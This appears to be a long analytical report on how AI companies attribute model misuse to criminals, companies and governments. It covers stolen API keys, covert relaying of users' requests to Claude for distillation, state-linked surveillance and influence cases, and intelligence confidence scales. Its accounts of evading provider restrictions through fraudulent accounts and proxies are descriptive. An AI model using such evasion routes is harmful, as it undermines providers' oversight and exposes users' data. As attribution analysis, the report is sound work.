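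Anthropic's account of GTG-50014, a set of suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, contains a similar clue. The attackers used one victim's key for about three weeks, probed other organisations with it and broke into a French retail chain. An operator known as "frkoo" also continued to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards, which posed as a French police site. The key's owner had no reason to work on the shop, so that work is better evidence of who was using the key than the owner's registration details.

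Switches between keys can also help investigators. An investigator might see work on a target stop under one customer's key and resume under another's, with the same files and instructions. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole keys from a company that supplied AI services and automatically switched from their own keys to the stolen ones. The criminal then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days from the same infrastructure.

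Keys and logins can also pass between several people. The Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group GTG-50021 sold cheap access to "Claude", but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Its software stole the customers' real Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. A stranger could therefore use a customer's account for an attack while it was still registered to the customer. A thief could also target someone to frame them, although the thieves in these cases seem to have taken whatever keys they could find.

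### Companies that relay their own users

People who buy from a reseller usually know they are trying to reach Claude, but Anthropic also describes companies whose users had no idea. According to its September report, Moonshot silently forwarded some Kimi users' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, so a typical account would have looked no busier than an ordinary person's.

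One of these users uploaded surveillance data about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. Some of the cameras were outside facilities of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. Others were outside a major state-owned company and institutes of a state electronics group. Anthropic judged that the user was likely affiliated with the PLA. This mix of locations fits that judgment, but it would also fit a user working for the police or a security contractor.

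The user thought they were using a Chinese model, and Moonshot had decided to send the data to an American company. The account details would have wrongly pointed to Singapore or Japan, and the content alone would have wrongly suggested that the Chinese military was evading Anthropic's restrictions to use Claude.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did something similar but chose users by the tools they used. It searched incoming requests for text that identified coding programs such as Claude Code, then relayed some of those users' requests to Claude Opus. The users whose requests it relayed included engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau and an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence.

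Xiaomi, by contrast, saved its users' conversations with its own MiMo models and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data. It apparently did not show users Claude's answers. The delayed replay makes working-hours analysis misleading, because the times in Anthropic's records would show when Xiaomi ran its software, not when the users were awake.

Anthropic does not explain how it distinguished relaying from replaying, but one way is to look at longer conversations. Software normally resends the earlier messages when it continues a conversation with a model. If a user's second message responds to something Claude wrote, the user must have seen Claude's answer. If the earlier answers all came from another model, the conversation may only be a replay of an old one. A single question with no follow-up would not show which had happened.

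### Transcripts sold afterwards

Some companies obtain Claude's answers without sending the requests themselves. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had bought transcripts from data vendors. The vendors got them from apps and routing services that had logged their users' conversations with Claude. An investigator could trace the accounts that produced the transcripts to the users or the services, but not to the buyer. SenseTime may have revealed its role by also using Claude to write the software that processed the transcripts and to monitor training.

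Anthropic also concluded that MiniMax had set up its own reseller through a shell company to collect transcripts. It pointed out that the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. This is weak evidence of MiniMax's purpose. Chinese customers can get Chinese models without a reseller, so an ordinary reseller might offer the same selection. MiniMax's ownership of the reseller would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish how it connected the shell company to MiniMax.

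### The distillation accusations and the replies

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Companies routinely do it with their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude. In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies of doing so and gives totals for five. The totals cover such different periods that the approximate daily averages are more useful for comparison.

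| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

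Anthropic had high confidence in its attributions to specific companies, but the companies have given few detailed answers. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September accusations, and that DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours. Their silence is poor evidence either way, since companies facing possible sanctions have good reason not to comment.

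The most specific reply came in July and concerned a different accusation. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had alleged that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5. According to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), Moonshot employee Randy Xian answered that Fable became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, which would have left 15 days to train a new model. This is a good objection to the idea that K3 depended heavily on Fable, although a company can add some training data late. It does not answer Anthropic's September report that Moonshot had mostly used the older Opus models and had done so since at least May.

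Shen also quotes experts who called the American accusations political and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. That argument, like much of the Chinese government's response, is about whether distillation is theft, not who controlled the accounts. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* summarises a statement in which the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the state newspaper *Global Times* that on 9 September the ministry called a new advisory from several American agencies groundless.

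Independent evidence is scarce. In February Anthropic said industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms in some cases, but it did not name the partners or the cases. According to the September report, Zhipu also targeted another American company's best model, so that company may have its own records. Anthropic published domains and a network address for the dating-app studio, but no comparable indicators for the seven AI companies. Outside confirmation would be particularly valuable because Anthropic competes with those companies and has asked the American government to act against distillation.

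The claim about Moonshot's relaying should be easier to check than most of the others. 林 points out that an online service's architecture and processing records can establish which model answered a question. If Moonshot won't release its records, Kimi users who saved their conversations could compare them with Anthropic's records. Long answers that match word for word would be very strong evidence of relaying if Anthropic's copies were dated moments earlier.

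### A Chinese company is not the Chinese government

Even if all these attributions are correct, they identify companies, not a state sponsor. Anthropic describes the seven labs as "PRC-based" but does not report that any government ordered the distillation. The labs also have a commercial motive, since distillation can save a lot of time and money.

Some Chinese companies have state ties, and investigators should consider them. The US Defense Department recently added Alibaba to a blacklist over alleged ties to the Chinese military, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026). But the listing applies to the whole company, and one department can work for the military while another copies a competitor's product on its own initiative.

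A company's customers are even weaker evidence of a sponsor. DeepSeek relayed data from a Russian defence agency, but that does not show that Russia's Ministry of Defence was behind the relay. Moonshot's likely military user is no better evidence that the PLA directed Moonshot. If anything, the case suggests that it did not, because a Chinese military sponsor would hardly want its surveillance data sent to an American company.

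## From an operator to a government

Investigators may know that a group of hackers works in Changsha, or that a team of propagandists works for a Chinese technology company, without knowing what part the Chinese government played. It might have ordered the work, paid for it, encouraged it or known nothing about it. News reports often call all of these cases "state-linked". Policy researchers and international lawyers draw finer distinctions, which help readers judge how much the evidence in a company's report shows about the government's role.

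### Degrees of state responsibility

Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012), a paper for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, sets out a ten-level "spectrum of state responsibility". Healey thought analysts had become fixated on tracing the attacking machines, which rarely worked, while policymakers often cared more about which government to blame. A government can deserve some blame for an attack it did not carry out, for example if it knew about the hackers and left them alone.

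| Level | What the government does | Is the attack legally an act of the state? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State-prohibited | Forbids the attack and helps to stop it | No |
| 2. State-prohibited but inadequate | Cooperates but can't stop it | No |
| 3. State-ignored | Knows about it and refuses to act | No, though the inaction may breach a separate duty |
| 4. State-encouraged | Encourages private attackers as a matter of policy | Not unless it later adopts the attack as its own |
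| 5. State-shaped | Gives private attackers some support | Not because of the support alone |
| 6. State-coordinated | Suggests targets or other details | Probably not because of suggestions alone |
| 7. State-ordered | Directs private attackers to act on its behalf | Yes |
| 8. State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of its own personnel, who carry out the attack | Yes, if they act in an official capacity |
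| 9. State-executed | Uses forces under its direct control | Yes |
| 10. State-integrated | Combines its own forces with private attackers | Yes |

The last column is a rough application of the international rules described below and does not come from Healey. A court would look at the facts of each case.

The levels measure how involved a government was, not how sure anyone is of it. An investigator can be certain that a government ignored some hackers, or merely suspect that it ordered an attack. TaoSecurity's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012), a blog post published nine months after the paper, recommended Healey's chart but noted that nobody seemed to be using the terms. Anthropic and OpenAI don't sort their cases by these levels either.

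### Instruction, direction or control

The legal rules come from *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ counts as an act of the state. This includes organs of a "territorial unit", so the rule covers a provincial police department as well as a national ministry. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions while acting in an official capacity. Article 5 covers private bodies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority.

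Contractors and volunteers usually fall under Article 8, which treats their conduct as an act of the state if they acted on the state's instructions or under its "direction or control". The test applies to each act separately. If a company has a contract to monitor dissidents for the police and its staff hack a bank on the side to steal money, the contract doesn't make the theft an act of the state.

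Courts have required a high degree of control before holding a state responsible for a group's actions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on Nicaragua's complaint that the United States was backing the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court accepted that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the contras, but did not hold it responsible for their violations of the laws of war, because nobody had proved that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations happened. The journal article *Determining U.S. Responsibility for Contra Operations Under International Law* called this result somewhat questionable. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test, "overall control", for organised groups in an armed conflict.

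The British think tank Chatham House (2026) applied these rules to hackers who work for Russia. It concluded that a government does not meet the effective-control test merely by funding a group, suggesting targets or tolerating its activities. Critics point out that the test dates from a time when proxies needed a state to supply their guns and tanks, whereas hackers can buy what they need cheaply. Some want a lower threshold, but governments that benefit from the current one are unlikely to agree.

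The United Nations has also published voluntary norms for governments. A 2021 report by a group of government experts noted that an attack launched from a country's territory does not in itself make that country responsible. Healey went further and wanted to hold nations responsible for major attacks launched from their territory or carried out by their citizens. The experts did expect a government that learns of such an attack to take reasonable steps to stop it. According to Chatham House, most governments that have published a position regard this as a legal duty, but the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not.

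The UN experts also asked governments to substantiate any accusation that another state organised an attack. A state that is the victim of an unlawful attack may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal. The CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre affiliated with NATO, notes that a government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state breaks the law itself, even if it had reasonable grounds for its mistake. Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), a group of American and Chinese researchers, warned that their two countries' different ideas about public attribution were increasingly damaging relations between them.

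AI companies don't have to follow these standards. They can ban an account without proving anything about a government, since hacking breaks their rules whoever ordered it. Chatham House found that governments had accused each other of many cyberattacks but had never explicitly tied an accusation to a violation of international law. Article 8 is still a useful guide for investigators, who should look for an order or signs that officials ran the operation.

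### What the labels mean

"State-sponsored", "state-aligned", "state-linked" and "nexus" have no shared definition, and even one company may use the same term for quite different relationships. Anthropic called the GTG-34001 accounts "state-aligned" although it had linked their users to named Iranian state institutions. It used the same term for the organisations in nearly all its surveillance cases, including one organisation it thought was probably a contractor. It called GTG-04001, the operation in the Central African Republic, both "state-aligned" and "state-directed" within a few paragraphs. The two terms are far apart on Healey's spectrum, since people can align themselves with a government that doesn't know about them.

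The term "nexus" covers an equally wide range of claims. In its heading for GTG-34007, Anthropic calls two Iranian surveillance units "nexus actors", and in the text it links them to the security forces with high confidence. It also calls GTG-30004 an "Iran-nexus" actor, but names no institution behind that actor's profiling of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora.

In a June 2026 headline, OpenAI called two influence operations "PRC-linked", and it also used "PRC-origin" in the report. PRC (People's Republic of China) can mean the country or its government. A reader could easily take the headline to mean the government, although OpenAI could not establish who employed the people behind one of the operations. A company's stated judgement and the evidence around it are therefore much more informative than the label.

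### Orders and official recipients

Some of the best evidence of government direction comes from GTG-34007. Anthropic had high confidence that the group's two Iranian units were associated with paramilitary domestic security entities. Both units fed information into the Arman case-management system, but Anthropic said only that the government likely controlled the system, so this link would not have been enough by itself to show government direction. Anthropic also found that the users had responded to assignments from senior government officials, produced work for state-security customers and vetted candidates for official positions on the government's behalf. The vetting is particularly good evidence because a private company has little reason to investigate would-be officials unless the government wants the results.

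"Associated with" could describe either a unit inside a security force (level 9) or a contractor (level 7). Legally, this matters less than what the officials asked for. One unit built a Firefox extension that was disguised as a prayer-time tool and harvested social media users' identities. If officials ordered the unit to collect those identities, Article 8 would probably cover the collection even if the unit was private. Anthropic did not publish the officials' instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether they were that specific.

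Anthropic calls the GTG-84002 operation "UAE-directed" in its heading but claims less in the text, where it reports high confidence in a link to officials of the United Arab Emirates. A single user ran a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, with about 300 fake influencer accounts. The user also wrote testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE. The same user compiled files on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

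Anthropic's most specific evidence is an instruction file that named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. The user also prepared several documents for direct delivery to such officials. But consultants sometimes write for officials who haven't asked them to, and Anthropic could not confirm that the files on critics had reached their intended readers. Anthropic found that the user had funded the network of fake accounts, but did not report where the money came from. Internal documents described the network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset". This shows the operation was hiding a backer, but a private backer would also want to stay hidden.

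The work was probably too extensive to be a speculative pitch. The user gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions and ran five closely connected lines of activity at once. State direction is probably the best explanation, but Anthropic did not publish an order or a payment from an official. Either would be much stronger evidence than a list of recipients.

In GTG-04001, Anthropic linked the user to the Russian state through Politology, an influence organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group and reportedly came under the control of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, in late 2023. The conclusion therefore depends on the user's tie to Politology, Politology's tie to the SVR, and when each tie existed. Chatham House describes a similar change in Wagner's operations in Africa, many of which Russia's defence ministry has directly overseen since Wagner's leader died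 in 2023. Such a change in control could move the same work by the same people from level 5 to level 7 or higher within a year.

### Contractors and their clients

A contractor's activity is hard to attribute to a government because the government can be a customer without ordering everything the firm does. In GTG-14022, Anthropic had medium confidence that the user was a contractor for government clients. The user's system turned 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials. Some briefings made recommendations to specific ministries or proposed enforcement that only a state could carry out. The user also kept a version-controlled operating manual.

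The recommendations are good evidence of who was supposed to read the briefings, but weaker evidence that those readers had commissioned them, since a company might produce samples to attract a client. The daily volume makes it less likely that these were samples, because few companies would do that much unpaid work for long. Even if a ministry paid for every briefing, it might have let the contractor choose which dissidents to monitor and how. It would then be unclear whether the ministry had directed the monitoring.

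The user in GTG-14010 tried to recruit informants in Syria by offering payment, and also drafted tenders and brochures for surveillance platforms. The brochures were aimed at bureau-level offices of the Chinese government, which suggested to Anthropic that the user worked for a vendor.

Anthropic expressed low confidence only about whether the user was a contractor or an officer. It called the operation "government-aligned" without giving a confidence level. The recruitment attempts would be acts of the state under Article 4 if the user was an officer, or under Article 8 if the user was a contractor and state security had ordered them. The user might also have been a vendor who recruited informants without an order, hoping to sell what the informants learned. This seems less likely, given the user's interest in targets whose relatives were still in Xinjiang.

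OpenAI found a similar business in the first of its June cases, "Data Center Bandwagon", the campaign that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills. (OpenAI had its own interest in that debate.) It concluded that the users were likely part of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They had asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports, and had uploaded a document on how to influence public opinion and how to set up accounts that platforms would not detect. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents, including Teacher Li, which is much more distinctive of the government's priorities than complaining about electricity bills.

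The work reports are good evidence that the users were employed and reported to someone. OpenAI did not explain how it identified the employer as a technology company or its clients as provincial governments, so outsiders cannot check the most important step. Even if the identification is correct, a provincial government may have paid for social media work other than comments about an American power grid. The team could have posted those comments for another client, for practice, or to make its accounts look like those of ordinary Americans. Article 8 would require a client to have asked for the data-centre posts, and OpenAI did not report that any had.

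OpenAI had less evidence in the second case, "Tech and Tariffs". Those users made cartoons and comments criticising American tariffs and technology policy, and asked for the cartoons to show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. Their prompts used terms consistent with China's public security system. They asked for risk assessments of protests, school bullying, crowd movements in Shanghai, petitioners and police incidents, and for a system to monitor "key persons" online. One user described their social media accounts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood platforms with comments.

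The range of local subjects is the best clue, since somebody who only wanted to influence Americans would not need to know about traffic enforcement or school bullying in China. But a police officer, a police contractor and a company hoping for police contracts might all ask for the same assessments. OpenAI judged that the accounts were likely supporting activities aligned with the Chinese Communist Party's interests, but said it could not establish the users' "precise institutional affiliation".

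It also found that one X account in the campaign had shared images previously posted by Operation "Nine-emdash Line", an earlier influence operation from China. OpenAI decided this was not enough evidence to connect the two operations. A connection would have identified the employer only if investigators already knew who was behind the earlier operation.

A contractor's independence sometimes makes little difference to the state's responsibility. In GTG-50027, a consultant probably based in Bamako used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Even if the consultant made every technical decision, the intelligence service's own use of the platform would be an act of the state under Article 4.

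### Students and freelancers

GTG-10007, the group in Changsha, could fit almost anywhere from level 3 to level 7. The operators ran reconnaissance against foreign governments and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Their agents also collected American military publications. Another program summarised and scored this material in the style of an intelligence report, then sent it to a distribution portal. The portal suggests that somebody else was going to read the results, which makes a customer more likely.

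The two undergraduates whom Anthropic identified may or may not have been working for a state. Students can work for a state, and one of them had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive cyber role at QiAnXin, another Chinese security company. But ambitious students might also build an intelligence platform and a collection of unpublished exploits to impress an employer or to sell. The hands-on break-ins at Chinese companies are evidence against a state order, because the Chinese government would normally have little reason to steal student data from a domestic education company. The operators may have done some work for a client and some for themselves.

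In GTG-27005, Anthropic judged that the developers of the Russian drone swarm were freelancers, not a state entity, and used most of their accounts only for ordinary freelance work. It also thought they had ties to a regional university that has a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences.

The Russian state may still have had a role. The developers tested their software against a fixed point in Ukraine's Donetsk region and trained it to treat Russian equipment as friendly, so the Russian military was the obvious customer. If their unverified claim of defence ministry funding was true, the case would be at level 5 or higher. But funding alone would not make the project an act of the state, for the same reason that US funding of the contras did not make the United States responsible for their crimes.

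### When a government only benefits

Knowing who gains from an operation is not enough to identify its sponsor. In two domestic influence cases, Anthropic had a plausible beneficiary but declined to name a sponsor.

The user in Kenya (GTG-54004) had Claude write tweets in batches of 50, made to look like the spontaneous views of ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping an increase in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Anthropic thought the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition, but it found no evidence of government involvement and could not identify the organisation responsible.

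The same user had promoted shops with the same method, under the name "Elkins Marketer". This makes it more likely that someone paid for those tweets, but the customer could have been the minister's office, his party, a wealthy supporter or a public relations agency. Only the minister's office would clearly be part of the state. A governing party isn't a state organ just because its leaders hold office.

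The Awami League stood to benefit from the Bangladeshi fake news operation (GTG-54006), but it lost power in 2024 and so could not have been acting as the government. India was another possible beneficiary, but Anthropic found no evidence of state involvement. One person with a script could easily have produced the fake news out of loyalty to the party or to earn money from online videos.

The fact that a campaign benefits a government is weak evidence that the government directs it, because governments and parties have many unpaid supporters. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government directs 30% of the covert political campaigns in its country and that all of these praise it. If half of the other campaigns also praise it, praise raises the probability that the government directs a campaign only from 30% to 46%.

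The International Court of Justice faced a similar problem in the Nicaragua case, in which the United States accused Nicaragua of sending weapons to rebels in El Salvador. The court noted that the rebels and Nicaragua's government had similar ideologies, that Nicaragua had a political interest in the rebels' success, and that many Nicaraguans, including soldiers, sympathised with them. It decided that this background made otherwise weak clues worth examining closely, but it did not treat the background as proof. It found the evidence insufficient to hold Nicaragua's government responsible for the weapons.

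It makes sense to treat motive this way in AI cases too. The UAE's interest in silencing critics of its role in Sudan makes the list of officials in GTG-84002 more significant. There was a similar motive to consider in the Kenya case, but Anthropic reported no document that tied the user to an official.

### Replies from governments

Neither Anthropic's accounts of these cases nor OpenAI's June report includes a reply from an accused government. The Chinese commerce ministry's statements about Anthropic's findings, described earlier, addressed the copying of AI models, not surveillance or propaganda.

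A denial alone would not help much, since a government would probably deny responsibility either way. Ambiguous remarks don't help much either. In 1985 Nicaragua's president, Daniel Ortega, told an interviewer that his country was willing to stop military aid from passing through its territory to El Salvador. The court refused to treat this as an admission, because his government had always officially denied supplying weapons. It gave more weight to signs that Nicaragua had acted on American complaints in 1981, including a report that it had stopped the use of an airstrip.

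A government's response after it learns about an operation can also indicate how it is connected to the group. The Changsha group broke into Chinese companies, so China's police would have an ordinary reason to investigate it. Arrests would suggest that the group was near the bottom of Healey's spectrum. If the police knew who the operators were and left them alone, that would be evidence for at least level 3, but it would not show that anyone had given the operators orders.

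## What the stated confidence levels mean

AI companies often attach phrases such as "likely" and "high confidence" to their attributions. These terms come from intelligence agencies, which use "likely" to describe how probable it is that a statement is true and "high confidence" to describe how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement are.

### Probability and confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees US intelligence agencies. Its directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives analysts seven terms for probability, each with a percentage band. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains a similar scale.

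| American term | Band | British term | Band (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
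| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks something is 78% probable has to round up or down. The British and American scales differ most in the middle. An American analyst would call a 42% chance that a government was behind an account "unlikely", and a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". Many readers would take these as opposite conclusions.

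Confidence is a separate scale from likelihood. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and got about 5,000 heads can say with high confidence that the next toss has a 50% chance of heads. Someone who knows that a coin is bent, but not which way, might also say 50%, but with low confidence, because a few tosses could change their mind. Similarly, an investigator with complete records for a server that two hacking groups share might know that one group launches 60% of the attacks from it. The investigator could then have high confidence in a judgement that this group is only "likely" to be behind a particular attack.

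The probability and confidence scales aren't fully independent. An analyst who calls something almost certain but has low confidence in the evidence should probably have chosen a lower probability.

An ODNI directive requires analysts to explain what their confidence depends on, such as the quantity and quality of their sources and how well they understand the topic. It also forbids them to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. But it doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. The UK government has analysts choose a level based on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

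Many attributions of AI accounts give only one of the two things these rules require, a probability and a confidence level. In GTG-14022, the operation that monitored Chinese dissidents, Anthropic gave only a confidence level for its judgement that the user was a contractor, and only a probability for the clients' ties to the state security or propaganda apparatus. An American intelligence analyst would write something like "The user was probably a contractor. We have moderate confidence in this judgement because the user's documents suggest paying clients, but we have not identified any of them."

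### How people understand the words

The CIA analyst Sherman Kent described the problem with verbal probabilities in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official told him he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

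Kent wanted analysts to use "almost certainly" for a likelihood of roughly 90% and "probably" for a lower one. "Possible" would mean only that something was neither certain nor impossible. By that standard, OpenAI gave no odds when it inferred a "possible intention" to recruit American officials in the Silver Lining Playbook case.

Official bands don't solve the problem if readers never see them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. They then measured how far each answer overlapped with ODNI's band by dividing the width of the shared part by the total width the two ranges covered. For example, if someone thought "very unlikely" meant 1–15% and the band is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points and together cover 19, so the overlap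 is 53%.

The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for people who also saw the band in brackets. A link to a table of the bands, or a pop-up with the numbers, helped much less. The 66% is surprisingly low, since those people could have scored 100% by copying the numbers. Some readers apparently adjust an official probability to fit what they already believe. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes another experiment, with 1,202 people and NATO's terms, in which numbers also improved agreement, whether or not the words appeared with them.

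AI companies could therefore make their attributions much clearer by adding numbers to their stated confidence levels. The result probably applies fairly well to the public audience for threat reports, because the people Wintle and colleagues tested resemble that audience more than they resemble intelligence officers.

### Whether analysts' estimates are accurate

An analyst's estimate of 90% could be wrong even if readers understood it perfectly. Analysts are well calibrated if about 90% of the statements they consider 90% probable turn out to be true.

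*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed 63,130 judgements about military, economic and political questions by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have done better if they had been less certain about everything. Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. This error was smaller, so the officials were more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. An investigator who asks only "Is this the Russian group?" could easily make the same mistake and wrongly conclude that it is. It may help to ask the same question about each of the other plausible culprits.

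The officials answered the surveys quickly, so these results measure intuition rather than finished analysis. Studies of finished analysis have had mixed results. The same article mentions 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident, and 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first but improved over time. Two minutes of training made the surveyed officials noticeably less overconfident, so the problem seems at least partly fixable.

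Investigators probably find it hard to become well calibrated at attribution because, unlike election forecasters, they may never learn whether they were right. An arrest, a leak or an operator's carelessness reveals who was using an account in only a minority of cases.

### What the companies' wording applies to

The table compares how three AI companies worded some of their attributions, what each phrase applied to, and what evidence they published.

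| Case | Wording | What the wording applies to | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, GTG-14022 | "high confidence" | Two clusters of accounts belong to one actor | Shared infrastructure, with no details |
| Anthropic, GTG-14022 | "medium confidence" | That actor is a contractor with government clients | Daily briefings, an operating manual, recommendations to ministries |
| Anthropic, GTG-14010 | "low confidence" | The user is a contractor for Chinese state security, not an officer | Tenders and brochures aimed at government clients |
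| Anthropic, GTG-24015 | "high confidence" | Claude's text reached Russian state media | Two exact matches, some similar headlines, one confirmed broadcast |
| Anthropic, GTG-84002 | "high confidence" | The operation had a link to UAE officials | An instruction file that named officials as recipients |
| Anthropic, GTG-34007 | "high confidence" | Two units were associated with Iranian security bodies | Descriptions of official assignments, vetting work and a shared case system |
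| Anthropic, distillation | "high confidence" | Particular Chinese companies ran the campaigns | Descriptions of methods, with counts of accounts and exchanges for some companies |
| Anthropic, GTG-20006 | "consistent with" | Public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard | Language, a handle, targets, names of malware |
| OpenAI, Chinese-language phishing | "consistent with" | Hacking that serves Chinese intelligence needs | Language and targets, plus a reused email address and similar code that pointed to known groups |
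| OpenAI, Data Center Bandwagon | "likely" | The users worked for a private company with provincial government clients | Work reports, but not how OpenAI identified the employer |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, TEMP.Zagros | No qualifier | The Gemini user was a known group sponsored by Iran | A script that exposed the attackers' server, but not how Google identified the group |

"High confidence" applies to very different claims in these cases. In GTG-14022 it applies only to whether two sets of accounts are linked, and in GTG-24015 to where some text ended up. Google's high confidence about the criminals' exploit script, described earlier, concerned whether an AI model had helped write it, not who was responsible.

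The table contains no high-confidence claim that a government ordered the work. Anthropic said that governments directed two operations, GTG-84002 ("UAE-directed") and GTG-04001 in the Central African Republic ("Russian state-directed"), but it gave no confidence level for either claim.

One confidence level can also cover several claims. Anthropic had high confidence in its attributions to seven Chinese AI companies. If this meant a 95% chance of being right about each company, and the attributions were independent, the chance of being right about all seven would be 0.95⁷, or about 70%. The attributions probably aren't independent, though. Several of the companies used the same proxy services and similar techniques, so one mistaken assumption about how to separate their traffic could affect more than one attribution.

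Even a "low confidence" judgment implies something about probability. In GTG-14010, Anthropic judged a contractor more likely than an officer, so it presumably thought the chance of a contractor was at least slightly above 50%.

### Attributions without a level

"Consistent with" is a particularly weak phrase, because evidence can be consistent with several explanations. OpenAI used it both for the Chinese-language phishing accounts, which it tentatively linked to a state, and for the Korean-language cluster, which it declined to attribute. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase whether OpenAI thinks a government was responsible.

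Anthropic gave no confidence level for the three Iranian propaganda operations in GTG-34001 either. It wrote that its investigation "found" that the users worked within or on behalf of named institutions. That wording sounds more certain than "high confidence". Anthropic may well have been more certain, since the users had named their own employers, or it may have left the level out for no particular reason.

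Google Threat Intelligence Group usually names established groups without a qualifier. In November 2025 it reported that APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, was using malware called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency team had already reported the same malware under another name. PROMPTSTEAL sent its requests to Qwen, a Chinese model, so Google wasn't attributing a Gemini account. Google did attribute Gemini use to TEMP.Zagros, and it stated without a qualifier both that Iran sponsors the group and that the Gemini user belonged to it. Outside researchers can check Iran's sponsorship against years of public reporting, but only Google can check whether the user belonged to the group.

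Google qualifies its attributions in other cases. It called another Gemini user a "suspected China-nexus" actor, and it left the experimental malware PROMPTFLUX unattributed, although the file names suggested ordinary criminals. Its unqualified attributions therefore probably reflect real certainty and not just house style, but Google doesn't say how certain it has to be to make one.

Some phrases that sound like attributions describe something else, such as the quality of the work. In GTG-17003, a user in China gathered public information about American microwave weapons and drafted briefings for senior party, military or security leaders. Anthropic judged that the user employed "state-grade tradecraft", citing the use of more than a dozen databases and formal methods borrowed from Western intelligence agencies. In the same report, Anthropic warned that sophistication is no longer a reliable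 sign of who is behind a hacking operation. The same is surely true of research and report-writing, which are among the things language models do best. The briefings' intended readers are better evidence of a state link than the tradecraft.

### Definitions and track records

Anthropic doesn't define high, medium or low confidence in its September 2026 report, and OpenAI doesn't explain what it means by "likely" in its June report. Some security companies do publish definitions. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adapts a scale that ODNI had published:

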